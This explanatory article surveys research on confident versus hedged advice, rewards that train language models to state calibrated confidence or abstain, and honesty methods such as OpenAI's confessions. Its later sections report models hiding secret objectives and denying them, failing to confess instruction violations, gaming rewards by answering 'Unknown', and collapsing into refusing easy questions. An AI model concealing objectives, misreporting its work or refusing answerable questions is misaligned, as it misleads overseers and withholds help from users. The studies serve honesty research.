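| Learning whether the adviser was right | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
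| Cost a lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |
| Not possible | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could be chance. When the information was free, people moved 82% of the way towards accurate advisers and 53% towards inaccurate ones. When they couldn't get it, advisers' confidence had a large effect but their accuracy had none.

Free information also changed what people thought of the advisers. Among advisers who were always wrong, the confident ones averaged 2.39 for credibility and the unsure ones 2.98. Among those who were always right, the averages were 4.41 and 4.27, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Confidence therefore added little to an adviser's credibility when the advice was right and took away a lot when it was wrong.

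This accounts for both sets of earlier findings, but confidence also discouraged people from checking. Participants who had to pay for the information bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unsure and 0.63 times when it was confident. Even when the information was free, people in the first experiment who had watched an adviser miss five times in a row still moved 54% of the way towards its later estimates.

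Chatbot users are often in much the same position as the participants who never found out. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research showing that users rarely verify answers systematically and that a confident tone can create an illusion of competence.

### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about oneself

People can dislike an adviser who seems unsure without disliking uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested the two separately in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, then either made their own forecast and rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They judged confident advisers more favorably than those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability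 or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another.

When participants had to choose between advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. But participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

Expressing uncertainty can make advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's, which sometimes came with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value). In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with an interval, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

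This suggests that a model could give a probability without becoming less popular, which is encouraging for developers. But the participants were forecasting events that nobody could be sure of, so giving a probability may have shown that the adviser understood the problem. Many questions people ask chatbots have known answers, and a model that gives a 70% chance that a treaty dates from 1648 is mostly revealing that it doesn't know the date.

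*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* gives some support to this distinction. It finds that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but that this depends on how certain the situation seems. We should therefore be cautious about applying findings about forecasts to factual questions.

### Hedged answers from AI systems

In an early experiment in 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how 404 people responded to hedged AI answers. As Chen and colleagues summarize it, first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made participants agree with the system less and improved their accuracy. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

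"Not sure" is also the wording that made people think less of human advisers. The hedge that most reduces reliance on doubtful answers may therefore be the one people like least. The comparison is loose, because the experiments involved different tasks and one of them used an AI system. But if it holds, developers who choose the most popular wording will tend to choose hedges that people ignore.

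When an answer contains no hedge, its text gives people little help in judging whether it is correct. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well participants could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. Their judgments had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance. The models' internal confidence was moderately useful for telling them apart, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, but the explanations conveyed almost none of that information to readers.

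People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence, but this result was simulated. The researchers had the models write explanations that began by expressing low, medium or high confidence, regardless of their internal confidence, and then kept only the responses in which the two matched. No participant used a system that consistently hedged in the right places.

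Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. Most people lacked the expertise to do better. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

People who see a hedge learn that an answer is doubtful, but they still need to find a better one. Participants in this study could rely only on their own knowledge, whereas people at work can often open a document or call a colleague. Kim and colleagues' participants did become more accurate, so hedges can improve decisions, probably when people have a better basis for an answer.

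### Choosing the words

Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases. The table gives a selection.

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
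| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages in the table are all multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 judgments, so small differences mean little. For example, "I am sure it's" scored 84% and "I'm sure it's" scored 88%, but the contraction is unlikely to have made the answer more trustworthy.

The large differences are still informative. A speaker who is 95% confident could truthfully say "I'm not 100% sure", but people almost never relied on an answer that began this way. The word "maybe" may have contributed to this. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common hedges in chat models' answers were "I'm not sure", "I'm not entirely sure", "not completely sure" and "not 100% sure". If people ignore any answer that contains one of these hedges, they will reject many correct answers from a model that uses them to express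 mild doubt.

People also respond differently to the same phrase. About half relied on an answer introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's". People may have understood the phrase differently, or they may have agreed on its meaning but accepted different levels of risk. Stating a percentage removes the difference in understanding. If two people each need to be 75% sure before they act, and one reads "likely" as 60% and the other as 90%, only the second will act, whereas neither would act if told "70%".

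Percentages affect people, as the experiment with weights showed, but people don't apply them precisely. Participants who couldn't check moved 60% of the way towards advisers who said they were only about 30% sure. That may be reasonable, because an adviser who is 30% sure of a ten-pound range can still know more than the participant. But a low percentage won't reliably stop someone from following an answer.

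### Marking the doubtful part

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong on one point, so a hedge on the whole answer may be too vague to help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared three ways of marking uncertainty: on tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations an answer claims between things, and on the whole answer.

Marking individual tokens as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. Uncertainty marks on relations or on the whole answer, unlike token marks, made people less confident in their own final answers.

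Marks on relations also led people to click fewer links, run fewer web searches, and report relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They seem to have used the marks in place of outside checks. That would save time if the marks were accurate, but it is risky with signals as imperfect as those of most current models, so finer detail is not always better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier studies of highlighted passages and verbal hedges that only some types of uncertainty information help people rely on models appropriately.

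*Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant, and that trust typically declines once they check and find the references inaccurate. Citations, like a confident tone, are therefore most misleading to people who don't check.

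A blanket disclaimer, such as a line under every answer saying that the system can make mistakes, doesn't help users decide which answers to check, and neither does hedging every answer. The disclaimer may remind a new user to be careful, but an experienced user learns nothing from seeing it again.

### When most warnings are false alarms

Even when a system warns about particular answers, those answers will often be right. The model that Yona and colleagues simulated, with an AUROC of 0.71, had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. If it instead gave every answer but put a warning on those it would have withheld, then out of 100 answers, the warnings would fall on 39 of the 75 right ones and about 23 of the 25 wrong ones.

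More than 60 of the 100 answers then carry a warning, and more than 60% of those warnings are false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.85, about 43 answers carry a warning, and half of those warnings are false alarms.

These warnings are still informative, because an answer with a warning is wrong 37% of the time and one without is wrong 5% of the time. But someone who checks every answer with a warning will usually find nothing wrong, and may start to skip some. If they skip half, they will miss about 11 or 12 of the 23 errors the system flagged, as well as the 2 it didn't, so more than half of the original 25 errors will go uncaught.

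Frequent warnings can also make the system look less competent. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* finds that people see variation in an adviser's confidence as a sign of expertise. An adviser can even appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as that confidence varies more between predictions. A model that expresses confidence in some answers and doubt about others might therefore seem more expert than one that hedges every answer or none.

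Showing fewer warnings would reduce false alarms but leave more errors unflagged. Improving both requires separating right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Until then, a developer could save the most prominent warnings for answers where an error would do serious harm, and show milder doubts less prominently.

### AI advice and people's own "I don't know"

Someone who asks an AI system a question may then have to answer it, for example in a report to their boss, and they can answer that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects whether they give that answer.

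Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers picked questions that a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. People without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

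The next three experiments also tested the effect of financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only if they were more than 50% sure. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
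|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them away from correct answers they would otherwise have given. They were also far more confident. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

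Financial incentives helped a little. People consulted the AI less often when they had a choice, and those with AI got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far too rarely. In the third experiment, the published averages imply that people without AI lost about half a cent per question and those with it lost about 6 cents, when they could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

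Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about facts has reason to believe it about a film. Newer models often got most of these questions right, although GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one. People overrode the advice more often when money was at stake, which is better evidence of misplaced trust because it shows that at least some of them could have been more careful from the start.

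The researchers also counted tentative guesses such as "green?" as answers, so the figures for declining leave out some expressions of doubt. But the high confidence ratings make it unlikely that most of the extra answers were tentative. People declined to answer less often in the second experiment than in the others, perhaps because it asked them to rate their confidence, so they felt free to guess and then give a low rating.

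These results contrast with most research on advice, in which people listen too little. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgment, even when they were explicitly told how able they and the adviser were. This bias was especially strong with the best advisers.

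Part of the explanation may be that people defend an estimate they have already made but readily accept an answer to a question they can't answer. This can't be the whole explanation, since some of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants gave up right answers. Still, it suggests that a system's signal of doubt matters most when people know least about the subject, because little else stops them from accepting its answer. None of the five experiments varied whether the AI admitted doubt. An obvious next step would be to have it say "I don't know" to some participants and see whether they then say so too.

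### What people reward

Whether people reward honest doubt depends partly on when they give their ratings. The participants who never learned whether their adviser was right gave confident advisers higher credibility scores (3.54 against 3.20). A rater who can't check an answer is in the same position, which may help explain why reward models come to penalize hedges. If users instead rated an answer after finding out whether it was right, confident errors should lower the system's ratings more.

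That may not be enough to make a system hedge, however. When people in the second experiment by Sah and colleagues got free information about accuracy, sounding confident gained a correct adviser 0.14 points of credibility and cost an incorrect one 0.59. Suppose that ratings of single answers follow the same pattern, and that a system is right with probability *p*. Sounding confident every time then earns better ratings than sounding unsure every time if

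0.14*p* > 0.59(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 81%. The first experiment's figures, a gain of 0.33 and a loss of 0.61, put the break-even point at about 65%. This is a rough calculation, because participants rated advisers who were always right or always wrong. But it suggests that a fairly accurate system could earn good ratings by never hedging, even from users who discover every error. Hedging only the wrong answers would earn better ratings still, but the system would need to know which ones they were.

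There is less evidence on what people will pay for. Most of Gaertig and Simmons' participants chose the adviser who acknowledged uncertainty, but they were choosing advice on a forecast, and people choosing an AI subscription may care more about speed or price. The clearest evidence involving a price comes from Sah and colleagues, whose participants were more willing to pay to check an adviser who sounded unsure, although the confident advisers were wrong just as often.

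## Training rewards that pay for accurate confidence

A system trained on users' ratings may never learn to hedge, since a fairly accurate system can earn good ratings by always sounding sure. But if developers have questions with known answers, they can reward honest doubt directly. Some training rewards give a higher score for abstaining than for a wrong answer. Others score the probability the model states, and the average score is highest when that probability is accurate.

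### Paying for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that question. With these rewards, abstentions are reinforced whenever a question gets more wrong answers than right ones. For comparison, they also trained the models with a reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions, so abstaining was never better than guessing.

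The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it could also read retrieved documents.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstentions earn −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstentions earn 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Giving abstentions a reward of 0 prevented about five errors for every correct answer lost. The model also seems to have abstained on the right questions. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong.

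These rewards set the confidence threshold at 50% for every question. *TIAR* (2026) instead proposes a reward for abstaining that varies by question, from −1 when all the model's attempts succeed to 1 when they all fail.

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which raises the confidence threshold for answering to 75%. Compared with a reward of 0, this reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and errors by only 3.6 points. They consider this excessive abstention, but it is roughly the behavior the reward encourages. The figures imply that the extra answers the model withheld would have been right about 63% of the time, which is below the 75% threshold. Whether withholding them was a mistake depends on how much harm an error does.

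### Paying for a truthful probability

A model that only answers or abstains can't tell anyone that it is 60% sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The squared part is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

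*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.36 if it reports 60%, and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 if it reports 100%.

An honest model's expected reward is *p*², so it also does best by giving its most likely answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of just 0.09. The *y* term is essential because, without it, an honest model that is 60% sure would have an expected reward of −0.24, and it could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

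This reward is closely related to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a grader draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1, and counts the answer only if the stated confidence is above *t*. A right answer then earns 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one loses 2*t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three times what a right one earns, so the model breaks even on average if it has a 75% chance of being right. Averaging these scores over all thresholds gives exactly the reward above. By stating a confidence, the model is in effect choosing in advance which thresholds it would answer at.

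Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many questions hard to answer. The table compares this training with ordinary training for right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Before training | Right answers only | Confidence reward |
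|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Asking the model trained only for right answers to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

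That model's stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), but the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers did better (0.72). Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the stated confidence lacked. On HotpotQA, the confidence reward seems mainly to have taught the model to include that information in its stated confidence.

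### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Small changes to the reward formula can undo the incentive to answer correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of rewards on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

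| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, with the squared part doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared part alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the squared part changes an honest model's expected reward to 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. A model that is 30% sure then has an expected reward of −0.12, and does better by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, and a model does better by giving up whenever it is less than about 65% sure. Some models did learn to write "Unknown" with zero confidence, which doesn't mislead anyone but throws away right answers. On a set of harder math problems, both of these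 rewards drove accuracy to almost zero, although the same model could solve about half of the easier ones.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe from this problem. Some of these punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which might suit medical or legal uses. Models trained with them tended to state lower confidence. But being safe in theory didn't guarantee that a reward would train a model well. One of the most cautious rewards left Qwen2.5-3B with 33% accuracy on the easier problems in the harder math set, compared with 53% after training that rewarded only correct answers.

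### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

Most companies that use a model can't retrain it, but they can tell it how bad an error would be. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a confidence score, states payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and adds a few principles about truthfulness and humility. The model never receives these payoffs, and its weights don't change. When the model abstained, the researchers then had it give its best guess to check whether abstaining had been sensible.

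One test used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that were right.

This is a large improvement for a paragraph of text, but the model still answered too often. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%, yet only about 64% of the model's answers were right. GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 per question, while a model that declined every question would score 0.40.

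A simpler method also did slightly better for this model. When Zong and colleagues ranked its answers by stated confidence and kept the same number from the top, 32% of those were wrong. The full prompt beat this method on the other two models, narrowly for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and clearly for Llama-3-8B.

### When abstaining takes over

Training can make a model abstain far too much. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and various rewards for abstaining. Before training and without the option to abstain, Qwen-3-4B answered 67.5% of questions correctly and Granite-3.3-2B 46.8%.

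| Payment for abstaining | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Granite: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 61% / 39% / 0% | 49% / 51% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 60% / 33% / 7% | 46% / 46% / 7% |
| 0 | 56% / 27% / 16% | 15% / 6% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 48% / 10% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen's error rate fell by 22 percentage points and its share of right answers fell by almost 20. Its share of right answers also fell by about 7 points in the run where it never abstained, so that much of the loss may come from something else in the training, or from chance, because the test had only about 100 questions. Granite's collapse is too large to be due to chance.

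Granite's results make sense if we compare the reward for abstaining with the average reward for answering everything. Before training, answering everything would have earned Granite an average of −0.06 (46.8% right minus 53.2% wrong). Granite kept answering when abstaining earned −0.25, which is worse than that average, and mostly or entirely stopped when abstaining earned 0 or 0.3, which are better. For Qwen, answering everything would have earned 0.35, more than any of the rewards for abstaining.

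*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model trained with the option to abstain can stop answering even questions it can answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering on a test of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers made it answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the model had learned from the hard questions to decline easy ones too.

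The habit is difficult to reverse because a model that never answers never receives the higher reward that answering would bring. If *a* is the probability of answering, the effect of training on the decision is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 and about 0.008 when *a* is 0.008. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but its effect on this decision shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training appears to be going well. A 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after about 6,000 steps.

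Many training methods divide each score by the spread of scores in its group, which can also change the threshold without the developer noticing. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets about −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9. If the one answer is right instead, it gets about 2.65. Once the model rarely answers, a threshold the developer set at 90% has therefore in effect become 50%.

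A model doesn't always collapse when answering everything would earn less than abstaining. Wei and colleagues' Llama model would have earned far less than 0.5 by answering everything, yet it still answered two thirds of the questions when the reward for abstaining was 0.5. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied rewards with a safe option and a riskier attempt in seven setups, including abstention on grade-school math. No run ended in collapse if attempts initially earned more on average than the safe option. If they earned less, a run could sometimes recover if the model improved quickly enough. In a logic task where the safe option was an unproved claim, starting with a high reward for honest attempts and later lowering it kept the model at least 67% honest. With the lower reward from the start, the model was at most 47% honest.

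Developers can also penalize needless abstentions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that without such a penalty, accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. Che and colleagues instead remove the choice to abstain from training. Their model answers every question and learns to report its confidence, and a program then withholds answers that fall below a confidence threshold. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the program let through answers to 98% of the test questions, with 94% accuracy. They read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they haven't shown that the method works for confidence stated in words.

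Prompting can also make models abstain too often. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, prompted 11 models to list what they needed to know, rate their confidence in each item and then answer or abstain. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, but right answers fell from 86.9% to about 79%, so the method lost roughly two right answers for each error it avoided. Abstaining at random would have lost nearly seven. The trade may be worthwhile where errors do serious harm.

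A model can get better at abstaining without losing correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that raised the rate of correct abstentions by 7.3 points without losing any answers the model already got right. A competing method abstained correctly more often, but it lost 140 right answers and corrected only 33 errors.

### Calibrated on average

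Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of only 0.03 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was 0.69, about the level at which Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to withhold half of its right answers to avoid most of its errors. Yet the reward is higher for a model that can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. If it says "60%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its average reward is 0.36. If it says "90%" for the first group and "30%" for the second, its average reward is (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. So a model trained with this reward that doesn't separate the two groups probably can't, or hasn't learned to.

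Changing what the model learns from can help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets a target confidence for each response that combines how often the model gets the question right with whether that response was right. A separate classifier may also do better than the model's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether answers were right. On math problems, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence, but it required running a second large model.

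### Confidence that doesn't guide action

A model may state an accurate probability but not use it when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that stated confidence helps predict when a model abstains, even after controlling for the confidence implied by its word probabilities. But the correlation between the two kinds of confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each predicted some abstentions that the other did not. Training a model's stated confidence may therefore leave part of its decision to abstain unchanged.

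Zong and colleagues' tests with more extreme scoring rules show that a model's decisions can depend only loosely on the stakes. Raising the announced penalty for an error from 1 to 100 left the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced it to 28.5%. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model should have declined every question, but it still answered about two thirds of those it would have got right. This fits Moon's finding that models treat a scoring rule as a cue for caution and don't calculate from it.

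### New subjects

The confidence reward helped Damani and colleagues' model on tests it hadn't trained on, but the model's calibration error there was 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question on these tests.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers to trivia questions were right, and used a program to withhold the doubtful ones. Compared with filtering by the original model's own confidence, this raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the same method scored worse than declining every question. Rewarding the original model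 for abstaining brought no consistent gain even on trivia, though each run used only 504 questions.

TruthRL transferred better. After training on CRAG, Llama's errors on HotpotQA fell from 49.0% to 14.9% and its right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On grade-school math, which is much less like CRAG, errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly. Wei and colleagues also trained a model without TruthRL, by having it imitate "I don't know" on questions it couldn't answer. That model abstained on 91.3% of the same math problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before training. Perhaps it had learned to say "I don't know" whenever a question looked unfamiliar, whereas TruthRL kept testing whether the model's own attempts succeeded.

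### Work without an answer key

All of these rewards require a judgment of whether an answer is right. For a legal memo or a business plan, the judge may have to be a person or another model, and the reward then trains the model to predict that judge's verdict. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 65% of wrong ones, as people did in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments. The judge will accept the answer 86% of the time, so the squared penalty would train the model to be overconfident, reporting 86% confidence instead of 60%.

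Long answers would be a problem even with a perfect judge. If a report makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. The reader can't tell from either number which claim to check. Tan and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence to each sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether a judge finds the sentence accurate. This locates the doubt more precisely, but a judge must still check every sentence during training.

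Free-form answers can also make this training fail from the start. On open-ended math problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce, and it never abstained afterwards. When they first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but its accuracy fell to 35%, from 46% before any training. It is unknown how serious these difficulties are in ordinary professional work, because the experiments used questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong.

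## Protected channels and written norms for admitting ignorance

A company can change where its employees admit doubt and what happens to them afterwards, though it can't adjust them with a scoring formula. Airlines, hospitals and other organizations have tried protecting people who report errors, training crews to speak up and coaching leaders to listen. AI developers have begun to try rough equivalents.

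### Reports that nobody will punish

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

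The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, normally within ten days of the incident.
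2. NASA removes the identifying details, adds the report to its database and returns a slip that proves the person reported.
3. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, the person can produce the slip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension.

The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or people the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. It also excludes incidents that reveal a lack of qualification or competence, so the system protects admissions of error better than admissions of ignorance. For example, a pilot who misreads a chart once is protected, but may not be if the mistake shows that they can't read the chart.

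NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but we don't know how many of these people would have filed without the immunity. Denmark provides a before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. According to Nørbjerg's account of the change at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

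Most of the increase must be incidents that Danish controllers would not have reported before, since they surely didn't start making 65 times as many mistakes. But the law introduced the duty to report along with the immunity, so the figures can't separate their effects. The figures also don't show that flying became safer, which depends on what Naviair did with the reports.

### A separate report, rewarded only for honesty

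OpenAI's closest equivalent is a method called confessions. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues described it in December 2025 in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, and tested it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model does a task and gives its answer, which is rewarded in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model has to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, assess whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about.
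3. A second model grades the confession for honesty alone.
4. Training uses that grade only to adjust how the model confesses. An admission of cheating doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

As with NASA's slip, admitting to something can't increase the punishment for it. But this protection is broader because it also covers deliberate cheating and incompetence.

The researchers used 12 tests designed to provoke misbehavior. In 11 of them, when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half of the time. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of attempts. This is a share of all attempts, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model broke instructions on 20% of attempts, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

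An earlier experiment suggests that models trained to own up in one situation can also do so in very different ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer, then admitted it when asked whether the answer was true. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as getting a user to reveal their email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

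When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and when it had no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false admissions, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. But training didn't make the model significantly less likely to carry out the secret objective.

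### Errors the model never noticed

Both methods depend on the model recognizing that it has something to admit. Joglekar and colleagues found that when the model failed to confess, it usually hadn't recognized that it had done anything wrong, and was only rarely trying to hide it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the false statements were about easy facts that GPT-4.1 would normally get right. The model learned to admit to statements it could recognize as false, which is different from admitting that it doesn't know whether a statement is true.

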